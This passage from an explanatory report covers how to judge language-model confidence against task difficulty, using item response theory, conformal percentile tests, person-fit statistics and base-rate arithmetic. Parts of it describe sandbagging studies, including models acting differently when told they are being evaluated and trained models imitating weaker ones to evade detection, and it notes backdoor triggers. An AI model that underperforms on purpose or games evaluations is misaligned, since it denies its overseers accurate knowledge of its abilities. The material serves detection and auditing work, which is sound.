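The contrast was sharper on questions without answer options. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from each of two collections, NQ-open and the much harder SimpleQA. With the quiz prompt, accuracy was 74% on NQ-open and 36% on SimpleQA, but confidence was 78% on both. When GPT-4o gave its confidence without answering, it was 75% on NQ-open and 25% on SimpleQA. With a third prompt, GPT-4o gave an answer and a confidence score one question at a time, and its confidence was higher on SimpleQA (87%) than on NQ-open (77%).

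Xu and colleagues suggest that producing answers leaves the model less able to judge difficulty, so it falls back on a typical confidence score. Another possible explanation is the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, since a model that hasn't answered yet has no answer of its own to favour. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

For GPT-4o, the method helps less than the paper claims. The paper reports that the method cut GPT-4o's average calibration error by 58.4% compared with the one-question prompt, but the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet seem to be swapped in its table. Recalculating them from the nine individual errors gives a reduction of about 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. The benefit can also depend on the number of questions per prompt. On expert chemistry, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 30.6% to 16.1%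 with ten questions per prompt, but only from 26.7% to 23.9% with five.

On easy questions, the method can make calibration worse. Llama 3 70B got about 90% of the college biology questions right with either prompt, but its calibration error rose from 5.0% with the quiz to 17.1% without answers. The model got only about 10% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 10 points of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. More fundamentally, the method gives one estimate for a whole group of questions, so it can help someone decide whether to use a model for a kind of task, but not which of the ten answers to doubt.

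*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) also found that large models trained with human feedback can be worse calibrated on easier questions. The worse calibration could come from underconfidence. A model that gets 95% of its answers right can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, but underconfident by much more.

### Comparisons with people

Xu and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are. They compared GPT-4o with the people in Moore and Healy's study. The people's estimates followed quiz difficulty more closely than the model's did. However, the original quiz questions weren't available, so the model answered different ones, and the comparison can't show how people and models would differ on the same test.

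Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave people and four language models the same kinds of task, including trivia, predictions of American football results and a drawing-recognition game. Both groups tended to overestimate how well they would do, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It*. This result doesn't show whether overconfidence grows at the same rate in people and models as tasks get harder.

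Don Moore, a psychologist who worked on LifeEval, has two newer studies under way that compare people with models. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) asks both to spread probability over the possible answers and checks whether they concentrate it too narrowly. In *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* (Social Science Prediction Platform), people and models guess how others answered a survey, then estimate their own scores and those of others. The platform collects researchers' forecasts of a study's results before the results come out. Forecasting closed on June 5 for the first study and on November 30 for the second, and neither had reported results by early December 2026.

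### Weak models and hard tasks

A task can be hard because of the task itself or because the model is weak. The second case resembles what psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves more than skilled people do. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested four models for this effect, giving each model 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Kimi K2 had the lowest accuracy, 23.3%, and was by far the most overconfident, with an average confidence of 95.7%.

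This is weak evidence, because some of the data must be wrong. Kimi K2 got only 6.6% right on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, where random guessing would get about 25%. The most likely cause is that the software misread its answers. The paper also gives Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence a mean of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. With that mean, the standard deviation can't exceed 34.7, the value if every score were either 0 or 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures are impossible for the same reason. Without Kimi K2, three models remain, and the most accurate of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was worse calibrated than Claude Haiku 4.5.

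The LSAT puzzles in Michael and colleagues' study offer a better comparison, because all 11 models answered the same 86 puzzles and their results fall into two distinct groups:

| Group | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 94% |
| The other seven models | 37% | 78% |

The same puzzles were easy for the stronger models and very hard for the weaker ones, whose accuracy was 59 points lower but whose confidence was only 16 points lower. All seven weaker models were overconfident, by between 26 and 55 points. Three of the four stronger models had confidence within 5 points of their accuracy, and o3 was underconfident by 15. The comparison uses only the 86 of 230 puzzles for which every model gave a usable response, so the exact figures might differ on the full set. But the gap between the weaker models' confidence and accuracy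 is much too large to be explained by chance errors in measured accuracy.

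## How can one tell that a score is unusual for its task?

Finding unusual confidence scores requires a measure of each task's difficulty and a record of the scores the model usually gives on tasks of that difficulty. Researchers have studied difficulty in detail, but there is very little evidence on whether unusual scores found this way are worth investigating.

### Human ratings and population difficulty

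Some test collections label problems by how hard they are for people. Bao and colleagues took 500 problems from each of two such collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC, to see whether the same problems are hard for models. Their reference group was eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

Population difficulty is the share of these models that failed a problem. Its rank correlation with the human difficulty labels was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. Models and people agree to some extent about which problems are hard, but a human label is a poor substitute for testing models on the problem.

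Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and correlated the two groups' difficulty values each time, to see how much population difficulty depends on the group. The median correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. Some of this disagreement is noise, since with four models a problem can have only five difficulty values. Still, a HARP problem that looks easy when measured with one small group of models may well look hard with another.

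### Item response theory

Counting failures treats every model alike, although a failure by a strong model is better evidence that a task is hard than a failure by a weak one. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Its two-parameter version gives the chance of a right answer as

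P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The number a, which the theory calls the question's discrimination, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. It does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

If a model has an ability of 1, its chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. For a question with a difficulty of 2, the chances are 27% and 12%. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same a.

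The formula is useful for judging confidence because it estimates a particular model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates on medical exam questions in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They estimated the questions' properties from 57 models, then estimated the abilities of 14 other models from 80% of the questions and predicted whether those models would get the remaining 20% right. The predictions were correct 83.3% of the time.

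The weak point is the small number of test-takers. An exam for people may have thousands, while a study of language models has tens or hundreds. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) warn that this can make the estimates for each question much less precise. They add that asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much, because it reduces noise without adding independent test-takers.

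The problem can be large. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, divided the models into two halves and fitted the formula to each half. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the 25 questions with the highest a in one half kept only 28% of that value in the other. Adding a statistical assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised the figure to 68%. With so few models, it is safer to sort tasks into broad groups such as "easy" and "hard" than to rely on an exact difficulty for each.

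### How closely confidence follows difficulty

Bao and colleagues then asked which confidence scores reflect difficulty. They tested one model at a time and measured difficulty from the other seven models' results. A model tends to be less sure of the problems it fails, so counting its own failures towards difficulty would produce some correlation even if its confidence were unrelated to the other models' results.

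The table shows average rank correlations with difficulty. Positive figures mean that the model was less sure, or wrote more, on problems that more of the other models failed:

| Measure | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 |
| Inconsistency when the problem is reworded | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 |
| Model's own rating of the difficulty, 1 to 5 | 0.466 | 0.390 |
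| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 (reversed) | 0.386 | 0.293 |
| Stated confidence, five labels (reversed) | 0.291 | 0.338 |
| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 |

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the whole solution. That average includes many tokens that reflect wording or layout more than the mathematics, which may be why token entropy does worst. Each row is based on four to eight models, not always the same ones, so the rows aren't a strict ranking.

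For stated confidence, the models had to estimate their chance of solving a problem without solving it. Difficulty accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking of these scores when the correlation is 0.386, and about 9% when it is 0.293. High confidence on a hard problem and low confidence on an easy one are therefore common. Such scores aren't necessarily mistakes, since a model may be good at something that most other models find hard, and should then be confident.

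Among problems the tested model had solved, inconsistency also correlated with difficulty, at 0.42 on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC, compared with 0.15 and 0.13 for token entropy. So if a model solves a problem but its answer changes when the problem is reworded, that is some evidence that other models would struggle with the problem. Among problems the model had failed, the correlation for inconsistency was only about 0.18.

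The pattern also appears outside mathematics. Bao and colleagues tested three models on reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge, and found a positive correlation between inconsistency and difficulty in all nine combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.24 to 0.48. However, their measure of difficulty is very coarse. It is based on only the two other models, so a question's difficulty can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

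A practical trial shows that such correlations may be of little use for judging a single problem. Bao and colleagues used consistency to decide which questions a small model should hand over to GPT-5.5. They chose questions with middling consistency, because both models often fail the hardest ones. When Phi-4 could hand over up to 20% of the questions, accuracy reached 76.4%, compared with 72.1% when the questions were chosen at random. For Qwen3-8B, the gain over random choice was about 0.3 percentage points, or less than one question out of 280.

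### Four example problems

Bao and colleagues give four HARP problems to illustrate how difficulty, consistency and correctness can combine. The tested model is Qwen3-8B, which answered each problem once in its original form and then in seven rewordings. The published difficulty figures include Qwen3-8B itself, so the table counts only the other seven models:

| Problem | Other models that failed | Original answer | Answers to the seven rewordings | Inconsistency |
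|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide 64 in the ratio 2:4:6 and give the smallest part | 1 of 7 | right | all right | 0 |
| Given that √(x + 2) = 2, find (x + 2)² | 0 of 7 | wrong | all right | 0 |
| Evaluate an expression in a complex number | 6 of 7 | right | 2 right, 3 wrong, 2 unreadable | 0.81 |
| Find how many squares of a checkerboard a card can cover | 7 of 7 | wrong | 2 right, 5 wrong | 0.86 |

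Answers are stable on the two easy problems and unstable on the two hard ones, so by this measure none of the four is a confidence anomaly. The mismatches are between difficulty and correctness, since Qwen3-8B failed an easy problem that all the other models solved and solved a hard one that most of them failed.

The square root problem also shows how a consistency score can mislead. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to all seven rewordings, so its consistency was perfect, but its original answer was different. Anyone who applied the perfect score to the original answer would have been fully confident in an error. The score should apply to the most frequent answer, and an original answer that differs from it is worth checking.

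### A percentile test

Since mismatches are so common, a useful test has to measure how rare a score is for the same model on tasks of similar difficulty. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Give several hundred tasks to a group of reference models that excludes the tested model, and sort the tasks by the share of those models that fail.
2. Collect the tested model's confidence on the same tasks, always with the same method, prompt and scale, and keep a separate record for each difficulty group.
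3. For a new task, have the reference models attempt it too, so that it can go into the right group.
4. Work out how rare the new score is within that group, and flag it if the result is at or below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a formula that suits the last step. If a group has n past scores, then for an unusually low score

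rarity = (1 + number of past scores at or below the new one) / (n + 1)

To test for an unusually high score, the formula uses the number of past scores at or above the new one. If the new task is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its score has at most a 5% chance of getting a rarity of 5% or less. This holds even when many scores are tied or the scores don't follow a bell curve, so the formula works for stated confidence.

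Suppose a model has answered 199 easy tasks and 199 hard ones, and most of its scores are bunched near 95% (all figures are invented):

| Stated confidence | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 4 |
| 95% | 140 | 90 |
| 90% | 25 | 50 |
| 85% | 8 | 25 |
| 80% | 4 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 8 |
| 60% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |

The model gives a confidence score of 80% on a new easy task. Six of its 199 past scores on easy tasks were 80% or lower. Counting the new score, the rarity is 7/200, or 3.5%, so the test flags it. On hard tasks, 30 of its 199 past scores were 80% or lower, so a new score of 80% has a rarity of 31/200, or 15.5%, and the test does not flag it.

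High scores are harder to flag. A score of 95% on a hard task has a rarity of 95/200, or 47.5%, so it is normal for this model even if the model gets most hard tasks wrong. A score of 100% is rare enough to flag on a hard task (2.5%) but not on an easy one (10.5%). If a model often states 100%, finding unusual certainty would require a finer measure, such as answer consistency or a probe.

The bunching also limits which false-alarm rates are possible. On easy tasks, no cutoff gives a rate of 5%, because flagging scores of 80% or lower gives about 3.5%, and flagging 85% as well raises it to about 7.5%.

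Small groups of past scores cause a different problem. With 19 past scores, the lowest possible rarity is 1/20, so the test can flag a score only if it is lower than all 19. The false-alarm rate is then 5% on average, but an unlucky set can make it much higher. The chance that none of the 19 falls in the lowest tenth of the model's normal range is 0.9 to the power of 19, or 13.5%. In that case, the test will flag more than a tenth of the model's ordinary scores from then on. Bates and colleagues stress this weakness because a user usually has only one set of past scores. They offer a stricter formula that limits the risk.

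Errors in estimating difficulty also affect which scores are flagged. If the "easy" group mixes tasks that no reference model fails with tasks that a quarter of them fail, the flags will tend to fall on the harder tasks. The same happens when a task looks easy only because a few reference models happened to know the answer. Because confidence also varies with the kind of task, as in the satellite study, it helps to group tasks by subject and type too, though each group then has fewer past scores.

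### Have researchers validated such a test?

To validate the percentile test, researchers would have to create cases with a known cause, such as a deliberate gap in a model's knowledge, and check how many of them the test flags and how often it flags ordinary answers. No published study appears to have done this for confidence scores compared with those on tasks of similar difficulty.

The closest work is Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*. They gave 20 models 100 difficult medical questions and used the Rasch model to estimate each model's chance of getting each question wrong. They then showed the models their own answers, asked for the probability that each was wrong, and compared the two figures with a measure called cross-entropy. If e is the expected chance of an error and c is the stated one, the mismatch on a question is

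−[e × ln c + (1 − e) × ln(1 − c)]

When a question has an expected error of 50%, a model that states a 50% chance of error gets a mismatch of 0.69, the lowest possible for that question, while a model that states 5% gets 1.52. GPT-5's average mismatch was 1.06 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.13, although their estimated abilities were similar (1.68 and 1.45). Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell to 1.59 when the researchers told the models how likely the tested models as a whole were to get each question wrong.

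These results support judging confidence against expected performance, but they don't validate a way to flag individual scores as unusual. The study reports each model's average mismatch and doesn't test whether a large mismatch on one question means anything. That average can depend heavily on a few answers, because the mismatch grows without limit as the stated chance of error approaches zero. The researchers also reached 100 test-takers by counting each model five times with different prompts, and five versions of one model are probably less informative than five separate models.

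Other validated tests use confidence scores but don't compare them with the model's usual scores at the same difficulty. *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) tests for contamination by comparing a model's P(True) on each benchmark question with its P(True) on a reworded copy. Significantly higher scores on the originals across the benchmark suggest that the model trained on them. When the researchers fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 new questions, the method flagged those questions but not others the models hadn't seen. They didn't use stated confidence because it had too few distinct values. Rewording keeps the difficulty about the same, so the method doesn't require grouping questions by difficulty, but its result applies only to a set of questions as a whole.

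Another approach compares a model's current token probabilities with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to detect when a provider quietly changes a model. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x", records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply, and checks whether their averages have shifted. It was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. The AUROC for telling altered models from unaltered ones was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly giving the models 100 algebra questions, which cost over 2,000 times as much. The method works only where the provider returns token probabilities, and it can detect that a model has changed but not how.

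Some tests use a fixed threshold. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags a reply if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. It detected nearly all the malicious outputs that models had been trained to give in response to a hidden trigger.

### Person-fit statistics

Educational testers have long had a related problem. A student who gets the easy questions on an exam wrong and the hard ones right may have copied some answers or stopped paying attention, even if the total score looks normal. Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely such a pattern of answers is, and l_z is one of the best known.

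Let P be the chance of a right answer that item response theory gives for this test-taker on a question, and let x be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

l_z = sum of (x − P) × ln(P / (1 − P)), divided by the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) × [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

The logarithm is positive for questions the test-taker should find easy, negative for hard ones and zero where P is 50%. Failing an easy question or passing a hard one therefore lowers l_z. Dividing by the square root puts tests of different lengths on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if P is accurate.

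Take a test with two easy questions, where P is 0.9, and two hard ones, where P is 0.1. Three test-takers each get two answers right:

| Pattern | l_z |
|---|---|
| Both easy questions right, both hard ones wrong | 0.67 |
| One easy and one hard question right | −2.67 |
| Both hard questions right, both easy ones wrong | −6.00 |

In practice, testers don't know a person's ability and have to estimate it from the same answers. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that l_z then doesn't follow the standard bell curve, even on long tests. Its values vary less than the curve predicts, so a cutoff taken from the curve flags too few people. Statisticians can correct for this or set the cutoff using data from real test-takers.

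Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based the cutoff on real models. They used 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and counted a refusal as a pass. Across 171 models behaving normally, a tenth had an l_z of −0.87 or lower, so the researchers flagged any l_z at or below that value. The standard normal curve would have put the cutoff at −1.28. The false-alarm rate is 10% for these models because they chose the cutoff to flag a tenth of them, but it could be different for new models.

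They then tried to catch models that behaved differently because of an evaluation. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request or only on some:

| When the model was told to be cautious | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the type of harm where it was weakest | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 | 97% |
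| On every request | 11 of 31 | 35% |

Sandbagging usually means hiding an ability, but the paper uses the term for all three, although the prompts made models look safer than they were and raised their scores. The statistic should work for either, because it depends on how improbable the pattern of passes and failures is, not on the total score.

The last row shows its main weakness. A model that is more cautious on every request just looks like a stricter model, because its pattern of refusals is normal for that level of strictness. To catch this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's estimated ability on 40 requests with an earlier estimate for the same model. That check caught 84% of the runs with caution on every request, and the two checks together caught between 94% and 97% of each type. However, the comparison needs an earlier result from when the model was behaving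 normally, and running two checks creates more opportunities for false alarms.

These results don't carry over directly to confidence scores, because l_z uses only whether each answer passed or failed. A model could state 20% confidence on every easy question and 99% on every hard one without changing its l_z. A version for confidence seems possible, since Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter formula to the probabilities that models assign to right answers. But they didn't use it to look for anomalies, and l_z would need a new denominator, because the current one assumes that every result is 0 or 1.

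The models in this experiment also followed an instruction in their prompt, and none was trained to avoid detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test where one team trained models to hide abilities and another tried to find them. The trained models imitated weaker models and so evaded the methods that looked only at outputs, while several methods raised false alarms over harmless quirks. A good imitation of a weaker model would probably have a normal l_z too, because its passes and failures would fit a lower ability.

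### Most flags can be false

A test that catches 90% of affected runs and has a 10% false-alarm rate sounds reliable, but most of its flags will be false if affected runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 100 is affected. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 are affected and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags 10% of the 990 ordinary runs, which is 99. Only 9 of the 108 flags are real, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

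P(affected | flag) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

A flag raises the probability of a problem from 1% to about 8%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. The flag therefore has some value, but anyone who treated each one as proof would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

The answer depends strongly on how common affected runs are and on the false-alarm rate:

| Share of runs affected | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real |
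|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 35% | 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Experiments such as the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measure the two middle columns. Nobody knows the first column for models in ordinary use, so nobody can know the last one either. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps most when affected cases are rare, but a stricter cutoff also detects fewer of them.

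A percentile test with a 5% limit can be expected to flag up to 50 of every 1,000 ordinary confidence scores. When a user checks many scores at once, Bates and colleagues recommend limiting the share of flags that are false instead of the false-alarm rate for each score. In the standard method, Benjamini-Hochberg, the user chooses q, the share of false flags to accept on average. The method sorts the m rarity values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most q × k / m, and flags the k lowest. For 1,000 scores and a q of 10%, flagging a single score requires a rarity of 0.01% or lower, which is possible only with at least 9,999 past scores in the group. With 199 past scores, the lowest possible rarity is 0.5%, so the method flags either at least 50 scores or none.

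For most users, a flag is therefore best used to choose which answers to check. More evidence can help a great deal if it is independent. In the first example, if an independent test with the same rates also flagged the run, the probability would rise from 8% to 45%. Repeating the original test would add much less, because an ordinary model with an unusual mix of strengths is likely to trigger the same false alarm.

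## What can low confidence on an easy task signal?

Suppose a model's stated confidence is about 95% for most easy facts but only 55% for the capital of Australia. The question might be faulty, oddly worded, or harder for the model than it looks. The provider might have changed the model, or the model might be underperforming on purpose. The low score may also signal nothing unusual, because many models are a little underconfident on easy tasks.

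### Ordinary underconfidence

Michael and colleagues found that every model they tested except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was consistently underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, two sets on which the models did very well. This underconfidence on easy tasks is part of the hard-easy effect, and it doesn't mean that anything is wrong with a particular question.

Not every model is underconfident on easier tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' confidence with their accuracy on a standard set of tasks and a hard set. On the standard set, Claude was underconfident by 2.5 points and the other eleven models were overconfident by 10 to 41 points.

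A low confidence score is therefore informative only if the same model rarely gives such a low score on similar tasks, which the percentile test measures. Even then, it may be a false alarm.

### Ambiguous and damaged questions

A question with two good answers can lower a model's confidence even if the model knows both. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid answers, and a model that knows both and gives each half the time has a consistency of 0.5.

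Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On clear questions, the models made many errors when semantic entropy was high (low confidence) and few when it was low. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar either way, so low confidence on those questions is a weak indicator of whether the answer is right.

Ambiguity is common even in tests that are supposed to have one answer per question. A Qwen model labeled about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a widely used trivia set, as ambiguous. On a set built to study ambiguity, semantic entropy for Llama 3.1 8B separated ambiguous questions from clear ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54, while a classifier using the model's activations reached 0.73. A simpler check is to spell out one meaning, for example by asking for the name of a word made by rearranging another word's letters.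 If confidence rises sharply, ambiguity probably caused the low score.

Other questions are damaged, for example because they lack a necessary condition, list the same option twice or have no right option. *BenchMarker* (2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard multiple-choice questions were for language models. In three sets, questions with at least two writing flaws were harder than the rest. The difference was largest in a set of algebra problems, where the average difficulty was 0.24 for these questions and −0.25 for the others. The flaws may not fully explain the difference, because the two groups could also differ in content.

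A wrong answer key can't lower the model's confidence, because the model never sees it, but it makes right answers look like errors and easy questions look hard. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such keys in about 21,000 questions that 114 models had answered. They looked for questions on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker models did. They fitted two curves for each question, one assuming that an extremely strong model would always agree with the key and one assuming that it never would. If the second curve fitted better, they treated the key as suspect.

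According to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the verdicts of several strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key. For example, one reference answer was that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key is much simpler and did almost as well, at 91.5%, so anyone with access to several strong models can run a rough version of this check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses patterns of responses to find flawed questions, which experts then review.

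### Misleading details and unfamiliar formats

A small change to a well-known puzzle can make an easy question misleading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on questions that are easy for people. In 8% of their wrong answers, the models solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

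Such a detail could lower the model's confidence by splitting its probability between the familiar answer and the new one. If the model instead gives nearly all its probability to the familiar answer, it may be confidently wrong. The exam didn't record confidence scores, so its results can't show how often each happens. A user can test whether the changed detail caused the low confidence by restoring the original. If the model then gives the textbook answer with its usual confidence, the change was the cause.

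An unfamiliar language can also make confidence scores less reliable. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions in African languages and in English. In the African languages, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probability (ECE of 0.561 versus 0.429). In English, the two were about equal. The software also failed more often to read the models' answers when the prompt asked for stated confidence. ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too low or too high, but a model's confidence on a task in an unfamiliar language shouldn't be judged against its record in English.

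The wording of the request for confidence can also affect the score. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to rate the same fixed answers to 100 trivia questions, using equivalent prompts with different wording. The scores changed by 4 to 8 points on average, so a drop of that size may have nothing to do with the task.

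Sometimes a low score comes from the scoring method and not from any doubt in the model. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from the words in a reply. The method gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a low score on an easy question about how to make yourself sneeze because the reply contained phrases such as "I think", although the model gave the same correct answer each time. Michael and colleagues received a few replies that assigned 0% to every option, which they discarded, and 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe" instead of following the format. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* includes a model's stated confidence in its averages only if the software can read at least 80% of the model's scores for that wording of the prompt. Reading the raw reply is the quickest way to rule out this kind of error.

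### Easy for people, hard for the model

If a task is easy for people but hard for the model, low confidence is appropriate. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to find such tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted it, typically taking about a minute, and it stayed in the exam only if at least three of them succeeded. Each question also has three close variants, such as versions with different names or a different layout. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

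Eighteen models answered every question six times. The table shows the top five and two others:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

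The last column estimates how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a group. If c of the six recorded tries at a question were right, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The score for the group multiplies the results for its four questions, so a single slip reduces it from 100% to 33%.

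The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. A model with a 1% chance of error on every try would be right on all 16 only about 85% of the time. The top models erred on about 3% of tries, and would have scored about 60% if those errors had been spread evenly. They did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

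Checking a doubtful answer with a close variant of the question can often expose an error that repeating the question would miss. In most groups with any failure (61% to 85%, depending on the model), each of the twelve best models answered all but one of the four questions correctly on every try.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. People were most accurate on the vision questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. The human figures include questions that the researchers later removed, so only the order is comparable. Models did no better on questions that all four people solved than on those that three solved.

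Other models' results are therefore a better guide here too than how hard people find a task, provided the models attempt exactly the same question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined.

More reasoning can help identify the cause of low confidence. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose by 42 points on mathematics but only 3 points on vision. If more effort resolves the doubt, the model probably made a mistake in its reasoning, but if the doubt remains and the question includes an image, the model may have misread the image.

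Checking for low confidence would probably miss many of these failures. An AI judge read one wrong answer from each model for each question it failed, and found doubt or alternative answers in only 19% of them. A second judge found them in 13%. The first judge's figure was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But the judges didn't examine right answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge just as often when they are right.

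Models fail easy questions more often on the exam than in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that models got wrong. This selection method also picks up faulty questions. Of the 251 groups that passed the test with people, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 (46%) after an audit found ambiguity, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems. Selecting questions by low confidence may well pick up faulty ones too, so it is worth checking early whether the question itself is flawed.

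### A changed model behind the same name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways, including training it further, storing its weights with less precision, replacing it with a model trained to imitate it, and editing the hidden instructions that precede a user's message.

Chauvin and colleagues used their token-probability test to monitor 189 access points to commercially hosted models every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or about 0.9 per access point per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 access points. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes because they had no independent record of what the providers had done. Two providers replied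 to their questions but wouldn't give details.

A model can also get worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. A third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The last two faults could plausibly make answers less consistent, even on easy questions, though Anthropic didn't report any effect on confidence. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

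The software around a model can have similar effects. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding tool to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The instruction lowered results on one evaluation by 3%. The company found no fault in the service that runs the models.

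If a model has changed, unusual scores should appear on many tasks from a certain date, whereas a faulty question affects only its own score. Testers can tell the two apart by saving a set of easy tasks with their scores and rerunning them under the same settings. If 5% of a model's ordinary scores on such tasks count as low, two or three low scores out of 50 would be normal. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the tasks are independent, so they would be good evidence of a change.

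### Deliberate underperformance

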